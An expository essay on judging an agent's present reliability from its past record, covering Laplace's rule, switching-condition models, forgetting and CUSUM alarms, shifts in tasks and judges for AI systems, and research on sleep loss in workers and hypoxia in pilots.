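# Judging present reliability from past performance when people and AI systems change

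## Why a good record can mislead about the present

A track record is the list of an agent's past successes and failures at some kind of task. The agent may be a surgeon, a pilot, a self-driving car or a language model. People use track records to estimate reliability, meaning the chance that the agent performs a task of that kind correctly. They do this when they hire, license, insure, choose a hospital or decide how much work to give a machine. The estimate assumes that the past cases are comparable to the present one, though people seldom mention this assumption.

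An agent's record may not be comparable with its present performance because its condition, the internal state that affects how well it performs, may have changed since it earned the record. A pilot may have slept only four hours, or a car may be running last night's software update. In *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998) asked what chance a patient has of surviving heart surgery at a particular hospital today. A ten-year average helps answer that question only to the extent that today's operations resemble those in the average.

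### The estimate for a fixed chance of success

The simplest way to turn a record into a number treats the agent as a coin with an unknown bias. If the agent has succeeded in s tasks out of n, its estimated chance of success on the next task is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating the chance of success after an unbroken run of successes in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), and the same reasoning extends it to records that include failures. The rule starts by treating every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After each task, it gives more weight to the chances under which the result was more probable. The estimate is the weighted average of these chances, which equals the proportion of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no tasks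 the estimate is 1/2, and after ten successes in ten tasks it is 11/12, about 92%.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking history to go back 5,000 years, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Knowledge of the mechanism can outweigh the count of past successes, and it can lower the odds as well as raise them. Once someone notices that a pilot's oxygen supply has failed, a thousand earlier safe flights give little reason to expect this one to be safe.

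The formula assumes that every task, past and next, has the same chance of success, that given this chance the results do not influence one another, and that whoever makes the estimate starts out knowing only that the chance lies between 0 and 1. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, the economist John Maynard Keynes objected to the third assumption. He found it inconsistent to begin by calling the chance unknown, with all values equally probable, and to end with the definite answer 1/2 before a single observation. His objection has some force for short records, but the starting assumption has little effect on long ones. For an agent with 1,951 successes in 2,000 tasks, the two imaginary results move the estimate from 97.55% to 97.50%.

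Judging reliability from a record assumes that the chance of success stays fixed, and a longer record does not remove the need for that assumption. Laplace wrote that if someone changes the coin at every throw, the past sheds no light on the future and it would be absurd to take account of it. The logician John Venn later made a similar distinction, holding that a series of events has probabilities only if its proportions settle down rather than continuing to fluctuate. Most working people and AI systems fall somewhere between a fixed coin and one changed at every throw. A surgeon remains the same person from one operation to the next, but is in a slightly different condition after a night on call.

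### An agent with two conditions

Take an agent that succeeds in 99% of tasks when it is sound and in 70% when it is impaired. Suppose it was impaired in 5% of its past tasks. Out of 2,000 tasks it did 1,900 while sound and failed in 19 of them, and it did 100 while impaired and failed in 30. That makes 49 failures and a record of 97.55%:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.9755

The agent succeeds on 99% of tasks when sound and 70% when impaired, so its overall rate of 97.55% is slightly too low for the first condition and far too high for the second. Of the 49 failures, 30 come from the 5% of the work it did while impaired. Someone who knew the agent's present condition would use the rate for that condition. Someone who doesn't know it has to weight the two rates by the chance that each condition holds now. Weights of 95% and 5% are right only if nothing distinguishes the present task from one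 picked at random from the past.

Now let something distinguish it. A warning sign appears, say a slurred word over the radio or an unusual pause before an answer. Suppose the sign accompanied 60 of the 100 impaired tasks and 60 of the 1,900 sound ones. Among tasks with the sign, impairment is then an even bet, and present reliability is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.845

or 84.5%. The chance of failure has gone from about one in forty to nearly one in six, with no new failure on the record.

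New results move the estimate further. Laplace did the same kind of calculation for an urn of two balls, of which either one or both are white. After two white draws, with the ball put back each time, he calculated a probability of 4/5 that both balls are white and 9/10 that a third draw would be white. In the agent example, a sound agent completes five tasks in a row with probability 0.99⁵, about 0.951, and an impaired one with probability 0.70⁵, about 0.168. Starting from even odds, five successes therefore make it 85% likely that the agent is sound and raise its estimated reliability on the next task to about 94.6%. A single failure is thirty times as probable from an impaired agent (0.30) as from a sound one (0.01), so from the same even odds it leaves a 3% chance that the agent is sound and lowers its estimated reliability to about 71%.

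A failure is thus much stronger evidence than a success. Each success multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by only 1.41, so it takes about ten successes to cancel one failure. A success percentage doesn't reflect this difference. Even without the warning sign, a failure lowers the two-condition estimate from 97.55% to 81%, but it lowers the fixed-chance estimate for the same record of 2,000 tasks only from 97.50% to 97.45%. Which estimate is better depends on whether the agent really has two conditions. If it does, the fixed-chance estimate changes too little after a failure.

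### Why old evidence loses weight

The five successes above were all evidence about the agent's present condition because that condition never changed. If it can change, the example works differently. Before each task, a sound agent has a 0.5% chance of becoming impaired, and an impaired agent has a 9.5% chance of recovering. Sound periods last 200 tasks on average and impaired periods about ten and a half, so over a long period the agent is impaired 5% of the time, as before.

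A past result is evidence about the agent's condition at the time. It bears on the present only through the link between the two conditions, and with these switching rates that link weakens by a factor of 0.9 with each task. If an agent is found to be impaired and nobody checks it again, the chance that it is impaired ten tasks later is 38%. After twenty tasks the chance is 17%, and after fifty it is 5.5%, close to the long-run share. A clean test result also becomes weaker evidence in the same way, so uncertainty about an agent grows with the time since its last test.

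Switching also limits what good results can establish. However long the agent has gone without a failure, it may have become impaired just before the current task, or shortly before that and been lucky since. With the rates above, an unbroken run of successes never brings the chance of impairment below about 1.4%, or the estimated reliability above about 98.6%. Ten successes in a row nearly reach these limits, so the next thousand add almost no information about the agent's present condition.

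An old record is still the best evidence of how often the agent becomes impaired, how long the spells last and how badly it performs during them, and the calculations here require those figures. But it is a mistake to infer the agent's present condition from its long-run average.

The order of results in the switching agent's record also suggests that its chance of failure is not fixed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the mathematician Richard von Mises required that in a random sequence, no rule for selecting cases by their position or by earlier results should change the frequency of an outcome. The switching agent's record does not meet this requirement, because the agent fails in 2.45% of all its tasks but in about 17% of the tasks that come directly after a failure. This clustering can be detected only if the results are kept in order, since the total numbers of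 successes and failures do not show it.

In practice nobody knows the switching rates exactly, so people often have to use a cruder method called exponential forgetting. Each time a new result arrives, this method multiplies the weight of every past result by a constant slightly below one. With a constant of 0.98, the latest task has weight 1, the one before it 0.98, the one before that 0.98², and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so even a record of many thousands of tasks has the total weight of only about 50 recent ones. A result loses half its weight after about 34 tasks.

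If the weighted totals are used as s and n in (s + 1)/(n + 2), the estimate for a flawless agent can reach at most 51/52, or 98.1%, close to the ceiling that the switching rates produced. Weighting also makes the estimate respond faster when an agent deteriorates. If the agent becomes impaired and stays impaired, its weighted success rate falls, on average, from 97.55% to 92.5% after ten tasks and 80% after fifty. The unweighted estimate from the 2,000-task record would still be 96.8% after those fifty tasks, even with fifteen failures among them.

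Forgetting older results makes the estimate noisier. With a constant of 0.98, each failure lowers the estimate by about two percentage points, even when the agent is sound and still fails only its usual one task in a hundred. A constant of 0.90 leaves ten tasks in the count, so each failure lowers the estimate by ten points. A constant of 0.998 leaves 500, and a real change then takes hundreds of tasks to show. The right setting depends on how fast the agent's condition changes, which is hard to know in advance. The method suits drift, a gradual change in reliability, better than a step change, a sudden one, because it lowers the estimate smoothly and never signals that a change has occurred.

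### An alarm for a sudden change

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page devised the cumulative-sum chart for industrial production, where somebody has to decide when to stop the line. Steiner and colleagues (2000) traced its route into medicine, where de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994) were the first documented to use it on a surgeon's performance. They examined a cluster of failures in one surgeon's operations on newborns with transposed arteries. Such a cluster could be chance or a decline that calls for a remedy. De Leval's group found an indication of suboptimal performance, which retraining appeared to have corrected. Poloniecki's group later cited that work as showing that a cumulative sum would have caught the problem earlier.

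The chart works by keeping a running score. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, set out the standard version for tasks that either succeed or fail. Each result earns the logarithm of a ratio, namely its probability if performance has deteriorated divided by its probability if performance is normal. For the agent with two conditions:

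- a success adds ln(0.70/0.99), which is −0.35
- a failure adds ln(0.30/0.01), which is 3.40

The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. An alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold, here 5. The first failure raises the sum to 3.40. Five successes then lower it to 1.65, and a second failure raises it to 5.05, which triggers the alarm. After six successes, the second failure would raise it to only 4.70. So two failures trigger the alarm if at most five successes separate them, while ten successes after a single failure return the sum to zero.

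The floor at zero addresses the central problem with good records, which is that past successes can hide a later decline. Without it, the sum would fall to about −62 on average over 200 sound tasks. If the agent then became impaired, the sum would rise by about 0.78 per task, and the alarm would come about 86 tasks later. With the floor, it comes after about seven. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, describe this problem as a surgeon building up credit. They criticize a popular hospital chart, the variable life adjusted display, which plots expected minus observed deaths and has no floor. In one of their simulations, surgeons whose patients had a normal death rate of 10% lost six in a row, numbers 94 to 99. At patient 100, the cumulative sum was over its limit in every simulated case, while the display was over its limit in 32% of them.

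The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The standard measure is the average run length, the average number of tasks until the alarm goes off. It should be long while the agent is sound and short once the agent is impaired, and no threshold is best for both. For the example, the approximate figures are as follows, with the sum starting at zero.

| Alarm threshold | Sound agent: tasks until a false alarm | Impaired agent: tasks until a true alarm |
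|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 7 |
| 8 | 35,000 | 11 |

At a threshold of 3, a single failure triggers the alarm. Since unimpaired spells last 200 tasks on average, there would be about two false alarms for each real impairment, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm like that. At a threshold of 8, false alarms almost disappear, but impaired spells in the switching example last only ten or eleven tasks, so many would end before the alarm went off. A threshold of 5 is a tolerable compromise for these numbers but could be a poor one for others. The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm would be (an hour of checking, or a surgeon's suspension) compared with an undetected failure.

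The example is also an easy one, because impairment multiplies the failure rate by thirty. Real declines are often much smaller. Steiner and Woodall simulated a rise in deaths from 10% to 12.5%, using a chart tuned to catch a doubling of the odds of death. A hundred patients after the change, only 12% of their cumulative sums were over the limit. Tuning the chart to the smaller change raised that figure only to 15%. A single surgeon's record may be too short to reveal a decline of that size, in which case a chart that stays under the limit is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

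An alarm also does not establish the cause. Cordier and colleagues show one thyroid surgeon's chart, which signaled deterioration at operations 57 and 192. After each signal, the chart resets to zero and monitoring resumes, and the surgical team has to find out what changed, which may not be the surgeon.

### Which past cases to count

Every method so far involves a decision about which past tasks belong with the present one. The fixed-chance formula counts them all equally, exponential forgetting gives recent ones more weight, and the method based on the warning sign uses the 120 tasks that shared it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, after Hans Reichenbach, though Venn had described it in the nineteenth century. Any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one to use. A fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, for example,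 can be classed with English people, fifty-year-olds or consumptives, and the proportion who reach sixty-one differs from class to class.

A sensible rule is to define the class of past tasks by every feature that affects the result and leave out the rest. For the example agent, these features include the warning sign but presumably not the day of the week. Applying the rule fully, though, can leave very few tasks to count. There may have been only six past tasks of exactly this kind, done at night with the warning sign present. If the agent succeeded in five, the formula gives 6/8, or 75%, and one further result would move that to 78% or 67%. This is a very rough estimate of the right quantity, whereas the wide class of 2,000 tasks gives a precise estimate of the wrong one. One way around this problem is the two-condition calculation, which takes the 99% and 70% figures from the whole record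 and uses the present evidence only to decide how much weight to give each.

This approach fits Karl Popper's view of probability, which attaches probability to the conditions that generate a series of results rather than to the series. On that view, it only makes sense to speak of a surgeon's or a language model's reliability in a stated condition and on stated tasks. The standing objection to Popper's account, which also applies here, is that someone must still say which conditions matter. Records usually list outcomes and dates but seldom hours of sleep or the software version, so the most relevant set of past cases is often impossible to assemble afterwards.

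*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) ties any claim of reliability to a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. It treats the evidence as valid only while those conditions are materially unchanged, so the evidence expires when the model, the documents the system draws on or its software tools change. It calls for retesting whatever parts a change affects, even when the change is only to a prompt. This strict rule will be expensive for a company that edits its prompts daily, but skipping the retest means assuming that a small edit has small effects, which is also a claim about reliability that needs evidence.

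### The agent, the tasks and the judge

A falling success rate looks like a declining agent. Two other things can produce exactly the same fall.

The tasks may have become harder. Suppose a different agent, whose condition never varies, succeeds in 99% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. If 5% of its tasks are hard, it succeeds in 97.55% of them overall. If half are hard, its success rate falls to 84.5%. These rates exactly match the impaired agent's, although this agent has not changed.

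The judge may have become stricter. If the agent and tasks stay the same, with 97.55% of the work correct, but the judge begins to reject about 13 in every 100 correct answers, the recorded success rate is again 84.5%. Human graders' standards change over time, and those of an AI model used as a grader can too. A change in the agent, the tasks or the judge can also hide a change in another. A declining surgeon who is given easier patients may keep a spotless record, and so may a declining employee with a lenient supervisor.

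Hospitals have long dealt with shifting tasks, since patients differ so much. They use risk adjustment, which scores each outcome against the risk that the particular patient faced. In the version that Steiner and Woodall describe, tuned to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 5% risk adds 0.64 to the cumulative sum, and the death of a patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.29. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* reports that the mix of patients can still significantly influence how often these adjusted charts give false alarms. Without any adjustment, if harder tasks raise the sound agent's failure rate from 1% to 2%, the chart with a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 480 tasks instead of every 1,800.

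In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) consider changes in an AI agent's tasks and surroundings the main threat to its reliability. Even if a system scored perfectly on a well-built test before release, they would expect trouble, because any such test is a limited snapshot of what the system will meet. They distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same, from semantic shift, in which the right answers themselves change. A translation program that begins to receive legal contracts faces a covariate shift, which a well-trained system may cope with. A tax assistant faces a semantic shift when parliament amends the law, because the answers it gave last year may now be wrong. Flehmig and colleagues regard semantic shift as the more severe danger, since it invalidates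 the rules that the system learned. Assuming a perfect score isolates the problem they study, but it also leaves out changes in the agent itself, which may matter just as much for systems that are often revised.

The judge that scores an AI agent's work gets less attention than it should. Pan and colleagues note that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. They conclude that a reported failure rate reflects the particular version of the measurement as much as the model.

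Finding out whether the agent, the tasks or the judge has changed requires holding the other two constant. Giving the agent the same tasks again, with a fixed answer key, isolates a change in the agent, provided it has not learned the tasks in the meantime. Having today's judge mark last year's answers, without revealing their age, isolates a change in the judge. A change in the tasks is easiest to isolate by giving the old and new tasks to an agent that has not changed. This is sometimes possible with software, by running an archived version on both sets. A hospital cannot do this with a surgeon, so it has to rely on a statistical model of how risky each patient was.

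## People who are short of sleep

Tiredness is the most familiar way a person's condition can change while their track record stays the same. It is also one of the easier changes to study, because researchers can keep volunteers awake and repeatedly give them the same task.

### Time awake and the body clock

Sleep scientists usually explain alertness by two processes. *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces this account back more than forty years to experiments on animals. One process is a pressure to sleep, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, a cluster of brain cells that keeps time over roughly 24 hours and promotes wakefulness more strongly at some hours than at others. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) approximates performance by subtracting the sleep pressure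 from the clock's push toward wakefulness. During an ordinary day both rise and roughly cancel out, so alertness stays fairly steady. Late in the evening the clock's push fades while the sleep pressure is still growing.

In one study, 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours and took a reaction test every two hours. Their attention failed more often with each day of lost sleep, but even after three days it failed less often in the daytime than at night. A volunteer could therefore do better in the afternoon than he had before dawn, even though he had been awake longer.

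*Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews four decades of experiments and concludes that the two processes amplify each other, so subtracting one from the other is too simple. The evidence comes from laboratories where volunteers live on very long "days", in one case of 42.85 hours. The body clock cannot follow such a schedule, so over a few weeks the volunteers are tested at nearly every combination of clock time and time awake. In the 42.85-hour experiment, people who had been awake for 25 hours did almost normally on a symbol-matching test if their body clocks stood at about 22:00, when the push for wakefulness is strongest. At 06:00 on the body clock, they did fairly well if they had been awake for only five to ten hours, but were badly impaired after 20 to 25 hours.

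Many people work when they have been awake for a long time and their body clock is near its lowest point. A doctor who gets up at seven in the morning and is still on call at six the next morning, for example, has been awake for 23 hours and is near that low point. Someone who knew only the time, or only how long she had been awake, would have a poor idea of her condition.

### Counting lapses

The standard test of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance task, or PVT. *Maximizing PVT Sensitivity* (Basner and Dinges, 2011) describes a version in which a person watches a red box on a screen for ten minutes. At random intervals of two to ten seconds, a counter starts in the box, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. A response that takes half a second or longer is a lapse.

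The task is useful partly because it is dull. Aptitude and practice hardly affect the results, so a researcher can test the same person dozens of times and attribute a change in the score to a change in the person. Basner and Dinges compared ten ways of scoring the task, using 31 people kept awake for 33 hours and 43 people allowed four hours in bed on five successive nights. The number of lapses and the average response speed distinguished tired people from rested people well. The mean reaction time, which about 40% of published studies had reported, did worse because a few extreme values can dominate it.

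Lapses are a good measure because tired people are slow only some of the time. The drive to fall asleep competes with the effort to stay awake, and long delays occur unpredictably among responses of normal speed. Some of these delays are brief episodes of sleep. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* reports a 95% chance that a person's eyes are closed during a lapse of more than three seconds. A tired driver can therefore handle several bends in a row well, and each is only weak evidence that the driver is fit to continue.

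A lapse count on the PVT can't be converted directly into a rate of surgical errors or missed radar signals. Dijk notes that lost sleep impairs performance on simple tasks more than on complex ones, such as those that rely heavily on working memory. The PVT is best treated as a measure of a person's condition, and how much that condition matters depends on the job. Watching a screen for rare events is close to the test, unlike planning an operation.

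### Two weeks of short nights

Staying up all night is much less common than sleeping somewhat too little for weeks, which many people believe they have got used to. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, tested that belief on 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 at the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly assigned people to four, six or eight hours in bed per night for 14 nights, with no naps, and compared them with others who went three nights without any sleep. According to Van Dongen and Dinges, the four-hour and six-hour groups had 13 people each and the eight-hour group had 8.

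Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group. In the six-hour and four-hour groups they kept increasing over the two weeks, faster in the four-hour group, and performance on the other tests also suffered. By the end, the short sleepers had deficits equivalent to as much as two nights without sleep. Across all the groups, lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. A person who sleeps for the whole of a four-hour night exceeds that limit by about 4.2 hours a day, or 58 hours in two weeks. With six hours of sleep, the excess is about 2.2 hours a day, or 30 hours in two weeks. On this account, two weeks of six-hour nights impair performance about as much as one week of four-hour nights.

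Felt sleepiness, by contrast, rose over the first few short nights and then barely increased, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. A supervisor who asked these people every morning how sleepy they felt would have concluded that they had adapted, while their attention was still getting worse. Even the electrical activity of their sleeping brains, which researchers use as a marker of sleep pressure, changed little after the initial response. Pilots who are short of oxygen face a similar problem, because the brain they use to judge their impairment is itself impaired.

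How alert people feel still partly predicts how well they perform. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase*, Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016) paired alertness ratings with tests taken within 45 minutes of the rating. The 17 young adults in the study lived on 42.85-hour days. Eight had the usual proportion of sleep, and nine had the equivalent of 5.6 hours per 24. Of the four predictors tested, felt alertness was the best on its own, ahead of time awake, body-clock time and accumulated sleep loss. But people had at least one lapse in 56% of the tests they took when they felt most alert, compared with 92% when they felt least alert. A model that used only the ratings underestimated one average reaction time by more than 13 seconds. With all four predictors, the worst underestimate was about 1.1 seconds.

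The ratings were most misleading when people had a large sleep debt and took the test during the biological night, even if they had woken only two to ten hours earlier. Many night-shift workers start a shift in this state. They have recently slept and feel reasonably well, but they may be wrong about what they can do.

Ordinary performance records can mislead in the same direction. The volunteers in the 2003 experiment also took a test of quick addition and subtraction, which people get better at with practice. The eight-hour group improved steadily, while the four-hour group hardly changed. Van Dongen and Dinges point out that without the eight-hour group, a researcher would have concluded that short nights did no harm. Similarly, a trainee whose results hold steady through a month of short nights may be losing through tiredness roughly what practice should have added.

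Recovery from two weeks of short nights was also slow. Two nights with eight hours in bed removed only part of the deficit, whereas two nights with seven hours in bed brought performance almost back to normal after 88 hours awake. Van Dongen and Dinges caution that these are group averages and that a few vulnerable people could account for the difference.

### Records earned rested and records earned tired

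Some people do cope better than others. To find out whether this is a lasting trait, the Pennsylvania laboratory kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart, and published the results in 2004. The volunteers spent 12 hours a night in bed for the week before two of these sessions and six hours a night before the other. Across the two sessions that followed long nights, stable differences between people accounted for 68% of the variation in lapses and between 78% and 92% on the other measures. Differences between people affected performance far more than sleeping about four hours less per night in the previous week did.

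People's performance while rested only partly predicts how well they resist sleep loss. In the 2004 data, rested arithmetic scores explained nearly all the differences between people's scores when they were tired. But for lapses of attention, stable differences between people still accounted for 61% of the variation that remained after allowing for rested performance. The effects of sleep loss on how people felt, how well they did on thinking tasks and how often they lapsed were also largely separate, so a person could feel unaffected, do arithmetic well and still be among those who lapsed most. Age, sex and personality did little to predict who was vulnerable, although everyone in the study was under 39.

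Operations a surgeon has done at five in the morning after a night awake are much better evidence of how that surgeon will perform in that condition than operations done after a good night's sleep. There will usually be fewer operations done without sleep, so the estimate will be rougher. Collecting this evidence also requires tired surgeons to operate on real patients, which is one reason to use a laboratory test instead.

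Even a record earned while tired may be a poor guide if the person is now tired in a different way. Lo, Ang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, analyzed results from 57 adolescents aged 15 to 19 who stayed at a boarding school for 15 days. The students had two nights with nine hours in bed, then five short nights, as in a school week, then two more nights of nine hours and three more short nights. On the short nights, 28 students had five hours in bed and the other 29 had six and a half.

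In the first week, both groups worsened by about 1.8 extra lapses per test each day. In the second week, after a weekend of longer sleep, the six-and-a-half-hour group worsened by 1.9 a day, but the five-hour group worsened by 4.75. A comparison of the groups after the first week would have shown no sign of this difference.

Rested performance partly predicted who would decline. Adolescents with more lapses when rested deteriorated faster in the first week, but those with fewer rested lapses showed a larger increase in their rate of decline from the first week to the second. That increase is the second week's rate minus the first week's, so a faster decline in the first week makes it smaller. Judging by the size of the two effects, this accounts for about a third of the reversal. Adolescents who took in information more slowly when rested, as Lo and colleagues estimated from the pattern of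 reaction times, also worsened faster in the second week. The researchers looked for these relationships after collecting the data and call the analysis exploratory, so it is not yet a sound basis for choosing who works nights. It is some evidence against assuming that a person who got through one hard week will get through the next equally well.

### Shorter shifts for trainee doctors

If staying awake for long periods impairs people, an obvious remedy is to limit how long they work. Hospitals have tested such limits with trainee doctors in several randomized trials, with conflicting results.

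*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, 2004) reported that first-year doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, and 100 on a schedule without those shifts. A larger trial by Landrigan's group in six children's intensive care units, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), had the opposite result. Trainees made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when shifts lasted at most 16 hours, and 79 when they worked shifts of 24 hours or more.

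Two other trials compared whole training programs in the United States, 117 in surgery (FIRST, 2016) and 63 in internal medicine (iCOMPARE, 2019). Some programs kept the existing limits on shift length and others waived them, but all kept to an average of 80 hours a week. Patients fared no worse in the programs that waived the limits, within margins set in advance. FIRST measured deaths and serious complications, and iCOMPARE measured deaths within 30 days. These are crude measures of a trainee's alertness, since a nurse or senior doctor may catch a tired trainee's mistake before it harms anyone.

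The 2020 trial offers the best clue to why the results differ. Trainees looked after an average of 8.8 patients each on the shorter shifts, compared with 6.7 on the longer ones. Once the researchers adjusted for this, shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. The adjustment was a secondary analysis, and the hospitals had not assigned workloads at random, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The explanation is still plausible, because shortening shifts without hiring more doctors changes the doctor's task as well as their condition. A better-rested trainee with two more patients may make as many mistakes as before. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers between doctors, in which some information about patients gets lost.

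A limit on working hours also controls alertness only indirectly, because it restricts time at work, whereas alertness depends on time awake, the body clock and sleep over the past few weeks. A doctor can obey a 16-hour limit and still be working at six in the morning after sleeping badly during the day. The extra time off helps only if people use it to sleep, and after several weeks of too little sleep, one or two free nights may not be enough.

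### Tests before a shift

A more direct approach is to test people when they arrive and send home those who fail. This catches people who are already badly impaired, but passing is weak evidence of how someone will perform at the end of the shift. In a study by Bermudez and colleagues, sleep-restricted volunteers had an average reaction time of 297 milliseconds two to ten hours after waking, during their biological day, slightly faster than the 306 milliseconds of people who had slept enough. Twenty to 28 hours after waking, during the biological night, the sleep-restricted volunteers averaged 2,614 milliseconds, compared with 571 for the others.

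Both groups would therefore have passed a test at a good hour. Harvard Magazine's *Effects of sleep loss can be masked, not erased* reported related research showing that ten hours of sleep after a run of short nights lets people perform well for several hours, though their longer-term sleep debt remains. A pre-shift test is most likely to miss this debt in people who have just had one long sleep, which conscientious workers try to get before a night on duty.

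The length of the test also matters, because sustained attention deteriorates as people go on with a task. Ten minutes per person is a lot at the start of a shift, and researchers have developed versions that take three. *Adaptation across consecutive night shifts at 71°N*, a study of shift workers in the Arctic, used a three-minute version and counted responses slower than 355 milliseconds as lapses. The study acknowledged that a short test may hide impairment that appears only in a longer session.

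Repeating the test during the shift would solve part of the problem, but this is often impossible. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) point out in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* that an air traffic controller cannot stop watching traffic to take a reaction test. A driver on a motorway cannot take one either. The standard test therefore cannot be used during most of the time when its result would matter.

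### Forecasting alertness and reading it from sensors

A forecast can give some indication of a person's alertness between tests. Early models used the two processes to predict an average person's alertness from a sleep schedule, but they failed for many individuals because people differ so much. Newer models start from the average and adjust to each person's results. *Forecasting psychomotor vigilance test performance from facial videos* (Abe, 2025) describes the unified model of performance, which combines a person's past PVT scores with their history of sleep and caffeine. A phone app built on such forecasts can recommend when to have coffee. *2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness* (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a related US Army tool that anyone can use online.

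There is a strong case for making forecasts personal. When Bermudez and colleagues allowed their model to differ from person to person, the share of the variation in reaction times that it explained rose from 40% to 73%. Such a model makes sensible use of old records by using them to learn how a person responds to lost sleep, while estimating the person's present condition from recent sleep. But its forecasts depend on an accurate sleep history, and people's estimates of their own sleep can be wrong. Abe also notes that recent trials of personalized sleep advice among shift workers measured how sleepy people felt, a measure that did badly in the two-week experiment.

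A forecast is most useful if it leads to action, such as a nap before the hours when lapses are likely. In a version of the 88-hour experiment, 13 men took a two-hour nap every 12 hours, and their lapses increased much less than those of the men who got no sleep. But they performed poorly just after waking, especially at night and as their sleep debt grew. This matters for doctors on call, who may have to make a decision as soon as they wake.

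Researchers have recently tried to do without the reaction test. Abe describes a study in which Subramaniyan and colleagues estimated PVT scores from one minute of video of a person's face and fed the estimates into the unified model. They used 42 hours of data from 26 people who were going without sleep. The most informative sign was the proportion of time the eyes were closed in slow blinks. The forecasts were better than those based on group averages but worse than those based on real PVT scores. They could still be worthwhile for a driver who cannot take the test. But the volunteers were in a laboratory, had lost all their sleep at once, and were filmed after each test rather than while driving. Estimating scores from video of someone driving a lorry at night, after a month of sleeping six hours a night, would be a different and probably harder problem.

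Aich and colleagues used a wristband to combine heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate, blood oxygen and the device's own stress score into one index. They recorded it before and after work in 38 air traffic controllers, and before and after simulator sessions in 13 trainees. Among the trainees, the index changed significantly (p = 0.004), but results on the reaction test did not (p = 0.379). Among the working controllers, the change in the index was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.084), and Aich and colleagues treat that result as preliminary.

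The trainee result only weakly supports Aich and colleagues' inference that the index detects changes the reaction test misses. The index distinguished people before a session from the same people after it, and a person's heart rate may fall over a few hours of sitting for reasons unrelated to vigilance. The trainees' average reaction time improved slightly, from 531 to 501 milliseconds. The meaning of the index also depends on the work, because Aich and colleagues expect it to fall as vigilance declines in monotonous jobs but to rise when a controller is overloaded. They designed the index for monitoring during live duty, but the study did not test this, since the wristband recorded for about two minutes before and after each session. To show that the index works during live duty, researchers would have to compare its readings with controllers' mistakes on the job, which are rare.

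## Pilots who are short of oxygen

Lack of oxygen can take a pilot from normal performance to unconsciousness in minutes, whereas lack of sleep impairs a person over hours or days. In aviation, the usual cause of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body, is altitude. Air is about 21% oxygen at any height, but its pressure falls as an aircraft climbs, so each breath delivers less oxygen to the blood. Airliners keep the cabin at a higher pressure than the air outside. Engineers describe that pressure as a cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure.

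### What thin air does to judgement

The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25% of the body's energy at rest, and it needs a continuous supply of oxygen. Shaw, Cabre and Gant (2021), in *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation*, summarize what happens as that supply falls with altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, people do worse at new or very complex tasks, and by 15,000 feet they also do worse at some simple ones. Between 15,000 and 20,000 feet, they become confused, fix on one task and lose critical judgement, and some become euphoric. Above 20,000 feet, they have convulsions and lose consciousness. Tolerance varies a great deal, and some people pass out quickly at 18,000 feet.

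Pilots who are short of oxygen often do not notice that they are impaired, because hypoxia damages the abilities they would need to notice it. The AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2006), by Greece's air accident investigators, lists slow thinking, faulty memory and gross overconfidence among the effects, and compares the behaviour to drunkenness. Some people have no symptoms they can notice before they pass out. As with sleepiness, how people feel is a poor guide to how well they perform. A slow leak of cabin air is especially easy to miss because it lacks the obvious cues of an explosion or a lost canopy.

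The time of useful consciousness is how long a person suddenly deprived of oxygen can still recognize the problem and act on it. The AAIASB gives these averages:

| Altitude (feet) | Moderately active | Sitting quietly |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 25,000 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 30,000 | 45 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 35,000 | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
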